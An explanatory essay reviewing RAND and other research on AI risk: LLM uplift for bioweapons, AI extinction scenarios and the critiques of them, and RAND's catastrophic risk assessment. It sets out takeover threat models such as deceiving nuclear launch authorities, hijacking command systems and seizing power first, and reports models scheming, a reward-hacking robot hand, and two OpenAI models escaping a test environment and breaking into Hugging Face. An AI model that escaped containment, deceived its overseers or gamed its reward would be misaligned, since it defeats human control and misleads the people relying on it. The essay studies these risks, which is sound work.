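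Brent and McKelvey's main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian far-right terrorist who set off a large bomb in Oslo in 2011. Breivik had no scientific training, but he taught himself difficult chemistry from the internet and solved unexpected problems. They consider this work more complex than the laboratory techniques biologists use with animal viruses.

For *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) held conversations with three LLMs from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They judged that all three gave accurate guidance for recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, a test case that they believe applies to other viruses. In the final version, published on December 31, 2025, they call for benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) that cover everything a person would need to succeed, but they doubt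 that better benchmarks alone would be enough.

The Breivik case shows that one determined amateur could acquire practical skills without a teacher. But he did it without an LLM, so the case cannot show how much an LLM adds. It is also a single success, and people who try such things and fail are much less likely to become famous. Mouton and colleagues mention a group that failed, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make a biological weapon but did not understand the bacterium it was working with.

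A similar objection applies to Brent and McKelvey's conversations with LLMs, which had no comparison group and produced instructions that nobody followed in a laboratory. They showed that LLMs could write a procedure that knowledgeable readers judged correct. A novice would also have to recognize wrong answers and carry out the correct instructions.

### RAND's tests of AI systems

RAND has also been building its own benchmarks, which are cheaper than experiments with people and which researchers can repeat whenever a new model comes out. For *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 11 LLMs to write instructions for common laboratory techniques and graded the answers with a computer program. GPT-4 and Claude Opus 3 scored highest, and LLMs that were better at general reasoning tended to do better. The program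 seemed to grade about as well as human experts, but Persaud and colleagues say this needs a more rigorous check.

In 2026 RAND moved on to testing agents, which are LLMs that can use software and work through a task in several steps. In *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), a team tested whether eight agents could design DNA sequences that a laboratory machine could make. Models older than GPT-5 kept making the same small mistake, which would have ruined the result. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro avoided it and reliably passed every check. The team also had one harmless design from an older model made in a laboratory. After minor changes to the model's instructions, the design worked and made bacteria glow green.

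In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven LLMs could choose and run specialized programs that learn from biological data and help scientists design proteins or predict how viruses change. These programs normally take an expert to run, so an agent that could run them would remove an obstacle for non-experts. Many of the LLMs chose the right program for a simple function about 80 percent of the time, but all seven did worse when the question described a realistic project. They could operate two of the programs, though not consistently, and giving them more biological information did not always help. RAND began the study on its own initiative and paid for it partly with gifts through the Audacious Project, including money from Coefficient Giving and Jaan Tallinn.

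In both sets of tests, the LLMs often refused requests. Four of the eight in the DNA study refused every request that involved influenza. These refusals offer some protection, but a real attacker would try to get around them, and the researchers made no serious attempt to do so.

RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, have also rated the specialized programs. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they examined 57 advanced programs and marked 13 red, for high concern, and 15 amber, for case-by-case follow-up. A red mark means that a program has worrying capabilities, not that anyone has misused it. Their survey had found more than 1,100 such programs released since 2019, so the ratings cover only about 5 percent. RAND is now building a website to rate new programs as they appear.

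LLMs soon answer nearly every question correctly on most benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that this had happened quickly with all the biology benchmarks whose methods were public, including some designed to capture practical laboratory skills. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the questions that are still useful, using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Many questions no longer distinguished one model from another, but some hard ones did. Recent models had improved most on hard questions that experts think are relevant to real risks.

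The implications of a high score are still unclear. SecureBio, a group that tests AI for biological dangers, found that one unreleased model scored above every human expert on its knowledge tests, but results on longer practical tasks were less conclusive. In *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents*, Paskov, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn that such results depend on how the test is designed, and that evaluators often fail to explain their design choices. Benchmarks also don't measure whether a person could use the answers.

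### The laboratory trial of 2025

The best evidence on novices comes from outside RAND. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, work in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the latest LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone first had four hours of training in using LLMs.

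Using harmless materials, the participants worked on five tasks that together resembled producing a virus. They had goals but no instructions, and had to work out for themselves which supplies to use. The people who judged their samples did not know which participants had used an LLM. The LLMs in this study ran without the filters that block dangerous biological questions, unlike the LLMs in RAND's experiment.

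The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed them (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The groups did not differ significantly on this measure or on any single task, although the LLM group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69 percent of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others. That gap was significant among people who attended nearly every session, but this is weaker evidence because attendance was not random.

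The trial by Hong and colleagues also had low statistical power, despite having far more participants than RAND's. They had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the LLM group to finish the central tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers therefore combined the five tasks in a statistical model after the trial, and estimated that an LLM made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range makes a very large benefit unlikely, but it includes everything from a moderate reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling. When they divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the LLM group than of the internet group reached 21 of them.

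Participants who could use LLMs found them less helpful as the weeks went by, while those who couldn't became more convinced that LLMs would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful source.

### Comparing the results

In both the laboratory trial and RAND's red-team study, access to an LLM did not give people a large, obvious advantage over using the internet alone. The trial is better evidence because it was bigger and measured what people did rather than what they wrote. The models' refusals to answer could explain RAND's result, but they are a poor explanation of the trial's because the filters were off.

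The trial's results conflict with Brent and McKelvey's view of how much good instructions help. If accurate text were nearly all that novices lacked, many more people with LLMs should have finished. But the results give some support to their view of tacit knowledge. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group learned it without a teacher or an LLM.

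In the trial, LLMs often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and supplies for one of the central tasks. This obstacle was not a matter of tacit knowledge, because the mistakes could be corrected in writing. RAND's test of DNA design found that newer models had overcome a similar error. A trial with the models of late 2026 might therefore turn out differently, so the 2025 result does not establish a limit on what AI can do.

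LLMs already make a large difference to biology done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The contrast with Hong and colleagues' results suggests that laboratory work is now a greater obstacle than getting the information.

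One difficulty for every study of this kind is that evaluators don't agree on what uplift is. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that a RAND definition covers any improvement in human performance from AI, while Britain's AI Safety Institute was concerned with help to people who want to cause harm. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, warns that search engines now include AI, so a group with "only the internet" may be getting AI help too. It also points out that incentives can greatly change how people perform. Paid students are therefore a poor substitute for someone prepared to spend years on a weapon.

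*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a pilot study, proposes abandoning statistical tests and instead describing in detail how AI changes the way people work. Such descriptions can show why people fail, as the chat logs did in RAND's study. But a government deciding whether to restrict a model also needs to know roughly how large the effect is.

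An average effect can also be misleading because a catastrophe might need only one capable attacker. An LLM that did nothing for most novices could still be decisive for a few people who were already close to succeeding. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and recognize bad answers. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques.

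## Could AI cause human extinction? RAND's feasibility analysis

The experiments on biological weapons measured how much AI might help someone plan or prepare an attack, but they could not show whether any attack would kill everyone. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon examined that question in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, May 2025). They concluded that it would be very hard for AI to cause human extinction, but that they could not rule it out.

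Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, proposed the project. His co-authors, an engineer and a mathematician, had both worked on an assessment of global hazards by Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024). Vermeer (2025) described the work for a general audience in a May 6 opinion article in Scientific American, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

Hundreds of AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Vermeer cites it as evidence that AI researchers take extinction seriously. Vermeer dates the statement to 2024, but it came out in May 2023. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, an open letter two months earlier had asked laboratories to pause their largest AI experiments.

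RAND's experts had already disagreed about the subject in public. In March 2024, RAND's newsletter article *Is AI an Existential Risk?* reported on a panel of five of them. Two, Jonathan Welburn and Nidhi Kalra, did not think AI currently posed an irreversible threat, and Kalra pointed to humanity's long record of surviving disasters. According to The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*, Benjamin Boudreaux and Jeff Alstott, the founder of RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, thought AI did threaten humanity's future.

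### The hypothesis

Vermeer's team started closer to Kalra's position. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario "in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They reasoned that people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread for AI to kill them all with any tools it might acquire.

One convincing scenario would disprove this hypothesis, but failing to find one would not prove it, because someone else might think of one. The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis hard to disprove, since a scenario that would probably work but has one doubtful step is not enough.

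The team did not consider the collapse of civilization. They also asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, so they did not have to predict the goals of systems that nobody has built yet.

They also did not estimate a probability. Forecasters often put the chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10 percent, but Vermeer doubted that such figures help policymakers. Published estimates vary widely, which supports his view. Among the estimates of "doom" from AI listed in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the lowest is 10 to 20 percent, from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the highest is 99.99 percent, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Hinton said that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others include the collapse of civilization or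 loss of control, so the estimates are not all about the same event.

The team instead took three dangers commonly seen as threats to human existence and worked out what an AI would have to do to kill everyone with each. The technology site The Sociable quotes the report at length in *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* and calls the three cases war games, but Vermeer describes an analysis by three researchers, with no players.

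### Nuclear weapons

Vermeer and colleagues considered three ways in which AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government could give AI a part in launch decisions. AI could deceive the people with authority to launch, through political disinformation or false technical data. It could also break into the command systems and take control. They judged that strict safeguards prevent AI from causing a launch "at present", as ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) recounts, but that this could change if AI entered the decision chain or gained unauthorized access.

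The finding on extinction did not depend on those safeguards. Vermeer supposed that an AI somehow launched all of the roughly 12,000 warheads that nine countries own. Spread evenly over the world's land, each would have to cover about 12,000 square kilometers, an area larger than Jamaica. There are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. Even if the AI aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. The team therefore expected some people to survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter, a long period of cold caused by smoke blocking the sun.

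The asteroid comparison is the weakest part of this argument. The asteroid killed off about three-quarters of all species, so a war could produce much less ash and still be deadly to humans, who are large animals and depend on crops. People have stored food, fishing fleets and heated buildings, which dinosaurs lacked. But showing that some people would survive requires estimating how many could feed themselves through years of failed harvests, and that can't be worked out from the amount of ash.

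*Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* examined 17 threats and rated two as having "extinction potential" before 2100, both with a low probability. One was nuclear conflict followed by famine, and the other was malicious AI, including its use to create biological weapons. The nuclear rating conflicts with RAND's conclusion on nuclear weapons, though "potential" is a looser standard than that of Vermeer's team, which looked for a way in which the last survivors would die.

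### Pathogens

The second case was a pandemic that an AI starts on purpose. Past plagues killed enormous numbers of people without ending any large society for good, and Vermeer thinks that even a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. Suppose that a disease infects all eight billion people and kills 99.99 percent of them:

8,000,000,000 × (1 − 0.9999) = 800,000 survivors

The survivors would number more than a hundred times the minimum, but they would be thinly scattered. A city of a million would have about a hundred of them, and most villages would have none.

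The calculation assumes that everyone catches the disease. If some people avoid it, the number of survivors is the population × (1 − share infected × share of the infected who die), and small changes in the share infected matter a great deal:

| Share of people infected | Share of the infected who die | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 100% | 99.9999% | 8,000 |
| 99.9% | 99.99% | 8.8 million |
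| 99% | 100% | 80 million |

A disease that kills everyone it infects would still leave 80 million people alive if one person in a hundred avoided infection. Isolation protected American Samoa during the influenza pandemic of 1918. The territory closed itself to shipping and recorded no deaths from the disease, while neighboring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people.

Vermeer's team thought that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected, and that an AI could spread it quickly around the world. But some communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger. The AI would have to reach them by other means, at a time when the infrastructure it needed, the team wrote, "would almost certainly shut down". The team could not determine whether the scenario posed a likely extinction risk, and wrote that they "cannot rule out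 the possibility".

The scenario also gives humans a large role. The authors say that AI "has the potential to transform the design of synthetic pathogens", but, as ABC News notes, they still imagined people overseeing and carrying out the attack. This case is therefore partly about AI helping murderous people. Even if AI helped novices a great deal, it would remain largely unclear whether anyone could reach the last isolated villages.

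### Gases that heat the planet

The third case began as a study of climate change. Vermeer argues that if AI only sped up the warming that people already cause, humanity would find new places to live, near the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. He estimates that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic the world makes each year, would leave no part of the Earth habitable.

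This case came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The heat would reach isolated communities as well as cities, so nobody would have to track down survivors. In a passage that The Sociable quotes, the authors call the scenario "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". People could in principle cause the heating without AI, and the authors add that "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect".

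The scenario would require a lot of secrecy and coordination, which an AI might provide. Making 300 megatons of gas in ten years would mean producing 30 megatons a year, with enough factories, raw materials and storage to support that output. Governments and scientists already watch for much smaller amounts. In 2018, researchers detected unexpected emissions of roughly 13,000 tons a year of a banned gas that damages the ozone layer, and later work traced much of the increase to eastern China. Output in this scenario would be more than two thousand times as large. Air measurements would not detect stored gas, so an early warning would have to come from people who noticed the factories.

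### Four requirements

From the three cases, Vermeer and colleagues drew four things that an AI would need:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants or the means of launching missiles
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that some would help and the rest would not notice in time
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

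They concluded that the attempt would fail if any of these were missing. Vermeer still thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. Companies were already trying to make AI more autonomous and had observed systems that could scheme and deceive.

Operating without people looks like the hardest requirement to meet. Computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and an AI that killed most of humanity would also kill the people who supply them. To go on and kill the survivors, it would need robots that could run power stations and make replacement chips.

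The other requirements look less distant than they did in 2025. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment during a hacking exercise and had broken into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. The incident shows that AI can get into computer systems that its developers meant to keep it out of. A chemical plant would be a harder target, since an intruder would also have to operate the equipment. *How AI Could Kill Us All* (Klare, 2026) treats the incident as evidence that such systems will pursue interests of their own, which goes too far because OpenAI had set the models to work on cyberattacks. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* still judged that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios.

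Progress on one requirement can also be progress on another, so assigning a small probability to each and multiplying the probabilities would make extinction look less likely than it is. For example, an AI that could persuade engineers and officials could use them to gain access to physical systems.

The team chose not to ask what an AI would want, yet the first requirement on its list is that the AI intend to cause extinction. Vermeer defends this by saying that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. That seems right for a hidden program to manufacture heat-trapping gases, but people have driven many species extinct without intending to, usually by clearing their habitat. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that an AI could be dangerous without being hostile, because it might seek resources or continued operation as a means to some other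 goal, though they add that a capable AI would not necessarily do so. If an AI did have that motive and nobody could stop it, its industry might make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect, and it would not need to hide what it was doing.

### Time to respond

Vermeer and colleagues also argue that such threats would develop slowly enough for people to respond. The four requirements can then serve as warning signs. Governments could watch for AI systems that pursue destructive goals, AI control of dangerous industrial or military equipment, successful large-scale deception, and robots that can keep machines running without human help.

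The claim is most convincing for heat-trapping gases, since the factories would take years to build and the planet would take time to warm. A pandemic can move much faster. COVID-19 reached six continents within two months of the first public reports from China. Hunting down isolated survivors would take far longer than the first wave, but the governments that might have responded could be gone before it was finished.

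Deception is also a poor warning sign, because an AI that was very good at it would leave little evidence. And the whole argument assumes that people who noticed the danger would still be able to act.

### The Existential Risk Observatory's critique

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* mainly disputes the last assumption. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that informs the public about such risks, published it a month after RAND's report. The Observatory argues that an AI could first take power, which requires much less violence than killing everyone, and decide what to do with humanity afterward.

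Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940. The raid killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' nine million people, or about one in 8,000, and the country then surrendered. At the same ratio, a million deaths would be enough to make the whole world surrender. An AI might need to kill even fewer people if it could manipulate the news and social media so that people did not resist, or steal money and hire them. Once in control, it could cause extinction by "any means and over any timespan".

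The Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam, having lost a tiny part of its population. The Soviet Union lost more than 20 million people in the same war and did not surrender, so the Dutch ratio is not a general rule. Germany also had an army in the Netherlands, while an AI would need its own force or many people willing to act for it. German control lasted only five years because other countries were still fighting. An AI would have to control the whole world, or at least everyone able to resist, before it had unlimited time.

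On the forum LessWrong, one reader of the critique thought the Observatory had unfairly changed the question, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to techniques that might kill everyone, and loss of control doesn't make nuclear weapons any more deadly. Another asked for a concrete example of a strategy that RAND had missed. A defender of the critique replied that a ruler has simple options that an attacker lacks, such as ordering some of its subjects to kill others or having a small group build weapons under a pretext. The defender added that past genocides needed little technology once the killers were in control, and that an AI that stayed in power would have no reason to hurry.

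The critique weakens the broader conclusion that AI would find it very hard to kill everyone, although the reader who said it moved the goalposts is right about what RAND set out to study. In RAND's scenarios, the AI attacks while it still depends on human civilization, and the attack destroys its own support. The critique considers a different order of events. An AI that took power first could keep people working in the power stations while it built machines to replace them, and so meet the hardest of the four requirements with human help.

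The Observatory does not explain how an AI would take over the world. It admits that its account is speculative and that calculation could do little to prove or disprove it. As in RAND's analysis, an AI that wanted power would still need to control physical systems, deceive people and avoid detection. The dispute is therefore mostly about how easily an AI could gain lasting power, which the three case studies did not examine. Players face a related kind of AI crisis in RAND's Robot Insurgency game.

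The Observatory agreed more with the full report than with Vermeer's article. It approved of the focus on what AI could do, because an AI capable of taking control would be dangerous whether it pursued its own goals or a malicious user's. It also noted that, by the report's own account, two of the three routes to nuclear use, deception and unauthorized control, seemed to be serious risks. The researchers had excluded them as extinction threats only because they thought humanity would probably survive one nuclear winter.

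### Combined attacks and unknown technologies

Considering the three cases separately also understates what a determined attacker could do. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that such an actor "might choose to employ multiple methods together". A pathogen would not have to kill more than 99 percent of people if nuclear weapons then destroyed the places where survivors had gathered. The researchers also warn that a small population living in the ruins would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived to rebuild.

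Eight hundred thousand survivors are plenty for biological recovery, but that figure counts the people alive when the deaths from one cause stop. It does not account for the following winter, when many of them would have no fuel, medicine or working farms. For the same reason, nuclear weapons could still contribute to extinction even if they cannot cause it on their own.

A harder problem is that an AI might use something other than nuclear weapons, pathogens or gases. The Observatory complains that RAND's team gave no reason why a future AI should limit itself to these three, and that the team was trying to predict the plans of something much smarter than themselves. Vermeer mentions that some people expect a superintelligence to use nanotechnology, but his team did not include it as a case. Mirror life, the hypothetical organisms that RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology studies,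 is another candidate. The *Lancet* commission left it out because nobody has made it yet, so nobody can estimate the danger.

History gives this objection some support. In 1900, a careful panel of engineers could have listed every known way to destroy a city and would still have missed the atomic bomb, because nobody had discovered nuclear fission. Similarly, showing that known weapons could not cause extinction does not rule out an undiscovered weapon that could.

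But an appeal to unknown technology can support almost any conclusion. If a superintelligence can do things nobody can foresee, no evidence about particular weapons could count against the danger. Vermeer's team asked for a description because a description can be checked. People who believe in the risk also find it hard to give one. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over AI safety, wrote that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to ABC News. Any intelligence would also face physical limits, since even a brilliant machine needs energy, materials and time. RAND's analysis is more useful where it depends on those limits, such as how much gas it would take to heat the planet, than where it depends on what an AI would think of.

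Sienicki and Sienicki reasonably suggest that anyone who predicts extinction should have to explain each step, from the first failure through its worldwide spread to the failure of every attempt to intervene, survive or recover. Evidence for one step does not establish the next. By this standard, both sides' work is incomplete. RAND found serious gaps in two of the three routes and left the third unresolved, while the Observatory offered a different route but did not explain its first step.

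### Survival without control

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from two other permanent losses that people fear from AI. In an irreversible collapse, people survive but can never restore a workable civilization. In permanent disempowerment, humanity loses its influence over its own future and any realistic way of getting it back, though people might remain healthy and prosperous. Disempowerment could happen gradually, without any attack, as people handed more and more decisions to machines.

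RAND's team excluded both outcomes by definition. That was a legitimate way to narrow the question, but it limits what readers can infer from the answer. An AI that left ten million people alive in reservations and ruled them forever would not refute Vermeer's hypothesis, but few people would find that reassuring. At RAND's panel the year before, Boudreaux and Alstott had similarly said that humanity could suffer a catastrophe without dying out.

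The two dangers may also be stages of one process. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, an expert who expects AI to surpass human intelligence within about five years predicts that humanity could be "completely disempowered and go extinct", either suddenly or gradually. This is a version of the Observatory's argument. People who accept it will see loss of control as the event to prevent, whatever follows. Estimates of how many people would survive matter much less to them, because they don't expect the AI to win by killing people directly.

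### Recommendations and the argument against halting AI

Vermeer's recommendations depend very little on how likely extinction is. He proposes reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the gases that could overheat the planet and improving pandemic surveillance. All three would reduce threats from people as well as from AI. He also recommends AI safety research, even to readers who reject the extinction argument, because the same precautions would prevent smaller harms that are more certain to occur.

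He opposes halting AI development as a precaution, arguing that shutting it down "makes sense only if people don't care much about the benefits of AI". Because people do care, he thinks society should not give up those benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe, even extinction.

The first part of this argument is too strong. Someone could value the benefits very highly and still want a halt if the danger were large enough. A temporary halt would also only delay the benefits. Suppose a ten-year halt postponed medical advances that save a million lives a year, resulting in ten million deaths. If the halt also removed a one-in-a-thousand chance that all eight billion people die, it would prevent eight million expected deaths, slightly fewer than it caused. If the chance of extinction were one in a hundred, the halt would prevent 80 million expected deaths and would be easy to justify.

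The decision therefore depends on the probability of extinction, which the team chose not to estimate. Showing that extinction would be hard to bring about makes a low probability more plausible, but that could still mean one in a thousand or one in a hundred. The calculation also counts only people alive now. If future lives count too, as they did in Matheny's 2007 paper, Vermeer would need much stronger evidence to dismiss a halt.

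*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in the same month as RAND's report, reaches the opposite conclusion. It compares several possible government paths and finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all but one, in which countries build an "off switch" and then halt dangerous AI work. This recommendation follows fairly naturally from the paper's initial judgment that the present course is very likely to end in extinction, as Vermeer's does from the difficulty of killing everyone.

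Vermeer's article also does not raise the practical objection that every country able to build advanced AI would have to take part in a halt, or the work would continue wherever it was still allowed. By September 2026, Klare reports, Senator Bernie Sanders had called for an agreement with China to ban superintelligent AI. Two members of the House, one from each party, had proposed the smaller step of preparing to stop, in a bill that would require the largest companies to build a way to disable their systems quickly. A shutdown mechanism would preserve the benefits that Vermeer wants to keep, and it would also meet part of the Observatory's concern, provided that people could use it before an AI could prevent them.

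## How RAND ranks AI among other global hazards

Vermeer's team asked only whether AI could kill everyone. RAND had already taken on the broader question of how AI compares with other threats to civilization for the Department of Homeland Security. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) concluded that AI mainly makes other dangers worse, and that there is too little evidence to estimate how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

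### The 2022 act

Congress required the study. In June 2022, Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters introduced a Senate bill, the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), to set up a committee of government agencies on such risks. That December, Congress passed a version of it as part of the annual defense authorization act.

The law, now in the U.S. Code, requires the department and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to report to Congress within a year and every ten years after that. Each report must include expert estimates of the combined risk from all global threats over the next 30 years, and a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall over the next ten. For individual threats, the law requires estimates only "where reasonably feasible and credible". FEMA and the department must also plan how to meet civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe, assuming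 that infrastructure has failed and the military is too busy to help much.

The law lists "emerging technologies" among its examples of threats but does not name AI. RAND took the phrase to cover AI and synthetic biology, and dealt with synthetic biology under pandemics. RAND did the work at the FFRDC it runs for the department, so the subject came from Congress and a client rather than from RAND's donors. However, Matheny advised the team, and Alstott and Nevo put the team in touch with other scholars. RAND announced the results in *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* on October 31, 2024, ten months after the deadline for the first report to Congress.

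### Comparing six hazards

The team reviewed unclassified research and did no experiments or modeling. In September 2023 it searched for peer-reviewed articles from the previous ten years, along with government documents. Its main search of the Web of Science database found 625 articles in total across the six hazards.

For each hazard, the team considered deaths, damage to ecosystems, disruption of economies and governments, and "reduced human capability", meaning a loss of health, relationships or control over one's own life. They looked beyond deaths because an event that killed few people could still stop organized society from functioning.

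| Hazard | Likelihood | Trend over ten years | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Increasing | Few data and little rigorous modeling |
| Asteroids and comets | An object 3 km across about every 10 million years | Constant or decreasing | Craters and observations of the sky |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Increasing | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
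| Climate change | 2°C of warming is likely; the chance of more than 4°C is below 1% | Increasing | Good on near-term temperatures, weaker on tipping points |
| Pandemics | No single figure | Increasing | Strong for natural outbreaks, poor for engineered ones |
| Supervolcanoes | A supereruption about every 15,000 years | Constant | Clear but incomplete geological record |

Only two hazards have a stated frequency that can be converted into a probability over the law's 30-year period. The chance of a supereruption is about 0.2 percent (30 ÷ 15,000). The chance of an impact by a 3-kilometer asteroid or comet is several hundred times lower, at 0.0003 percent (30 ÷ 10,000,000).

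The findings omit the combined 30-year estimate that the law requires. Willis and colleagues argue that the hazards come from such different processes, and rest on such different evidence, that comparing them mainly by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal". This is a reasonable objection to adding an estimate based on craters to one based on opinion polls, but it leaves one of Congress's questions unanswered.

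The assessment therefore sorts the hazards on a chart by how far their effects would reach and how good the evidence is, rather than ranking them by how dangerous they are. Small asteroids are among the hazards with regional effects and good evidence, for which the team thinks ordinary emergency planning is enough. AGI whose goals conflict with human goals is among those with global reach and poor evidence. For these, the team recommends research, international cooperation, and strategies that would work tolerably well in many different futures.

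The team also took no side on Matheny's argument about future lives. They cited his 2007 paper as an example of utilitarian reasoning, which favors whatever does the most good overall, and contrasted it with the political scientist Joseph Nye's warning about a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one". They wanted a method that people on both sides could accept.

### AI as a multiplier

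Unlike an asteroid, AI has no physical effect of its own, so it can cause a catastrophe only through something else, such as a weapon or a person who acts on its advice. In the chapter on AI, Nidhi Kalra and Emily Lathrop compare it to "pouring gas on a fire".

They describe two ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Someone could use it to cause one on purpose, or it could influence an important system in ways that conflict with what people want. One cause of the second problem is a badly specified goal. In a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, a robot hand earned a reward whenever a human observer thought it had grabbed a ball. It learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grabbing the ball. AI can also fail in conditions unlike those of its training, or when someone deliberately tricks it, such as by using stickers to stop a self-driving car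 from recognizing a stop sign.

The nuclear example is the most convincing. The team thought a launch that no human intended was the least likely scenario. It was more worried that a false AI warning of an incoming attack might lead a president to retaliate, or that a government might strike first because it overestimated AI's ability to find all of an enemy's missiles. Geist worked on the nuclear chapter, and he and Lohn had raised this last possibility in 2018.

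The evidence on pandemics is weaker. The main example is an experiment in which Urbina and colleagues changed a drug-discovery program to reward toxicity and obtained designs for possible chemical weapons. But a poison does not spread from person to person, so the experiment provides little evidence about pandemics. The same passage cites RAND's own biology research for the worrying text an LLM produced, but does not mention that the red teams with LLMs planned no better than those without.

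On risks to the economy and infrastructure, the chapter cites the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in one day in 2012 because of faulty software. The team thinks that whether such a failure grew into a global catastrophe would depend more on how fragile and connected the systems already were than on any revolutionary ability of AI.

Treating AI as a multiplier also helps explain why its risk is so hard to estimate. If AI multiplies the yearly chance of nuclear war by 1.5, the risk it adds depends on what that chance would be without AI. If it would be 1 percent, AI raises the chance of war over 30 years from 26 to 36 percent. If it would be 0.1 percent, AI raises the 30-year chance from 3.0 to 4.4 percent. Nobody knows the yearly chance without AI or the multiplier. For some hazards, the multiplier could even be less than one, since AI might also help people develop vaccines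 or track asteroids.

The multiplier idea still appears in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists guide for policymakers, which warns that AI worsens existing risks, including cyberattacks and the spread of weapons.

### Loss of control and recovery

An AI that took power for itself would be a new hazard rather than a worse version of an existing one. The chapter calls the likelihood of this happening within a century "unknowable", but finds "no compelling evidence that such a scenario could occur in the next 30 years". It dismisses accounts of how a supercapable AI might cause a catastrophe as "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles".

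This is the least well supported judgment in the chapter. The footnote cites an article on whether AI could be conscious and a paper on whether sudden jumps in LLMs' abilities are real. But an AI could take power without being conscious, and its abilities could become dangerous gradually. A lack of evidence is also weak grounds for reassurance when the same chapter describes AI progress as deeply uncertain. Five months before the assessment came out, RAND had posted on its website *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), an article from the journal *Science* that lists "an irreversible loss of human control" among the risks that AI may soon bring. That warning was also a forecast. The two OpenAI models that escaped from a test environment in July 2026 provide some of the evidence that was missing in 2024, though they came nowhere near disempowering humanity.

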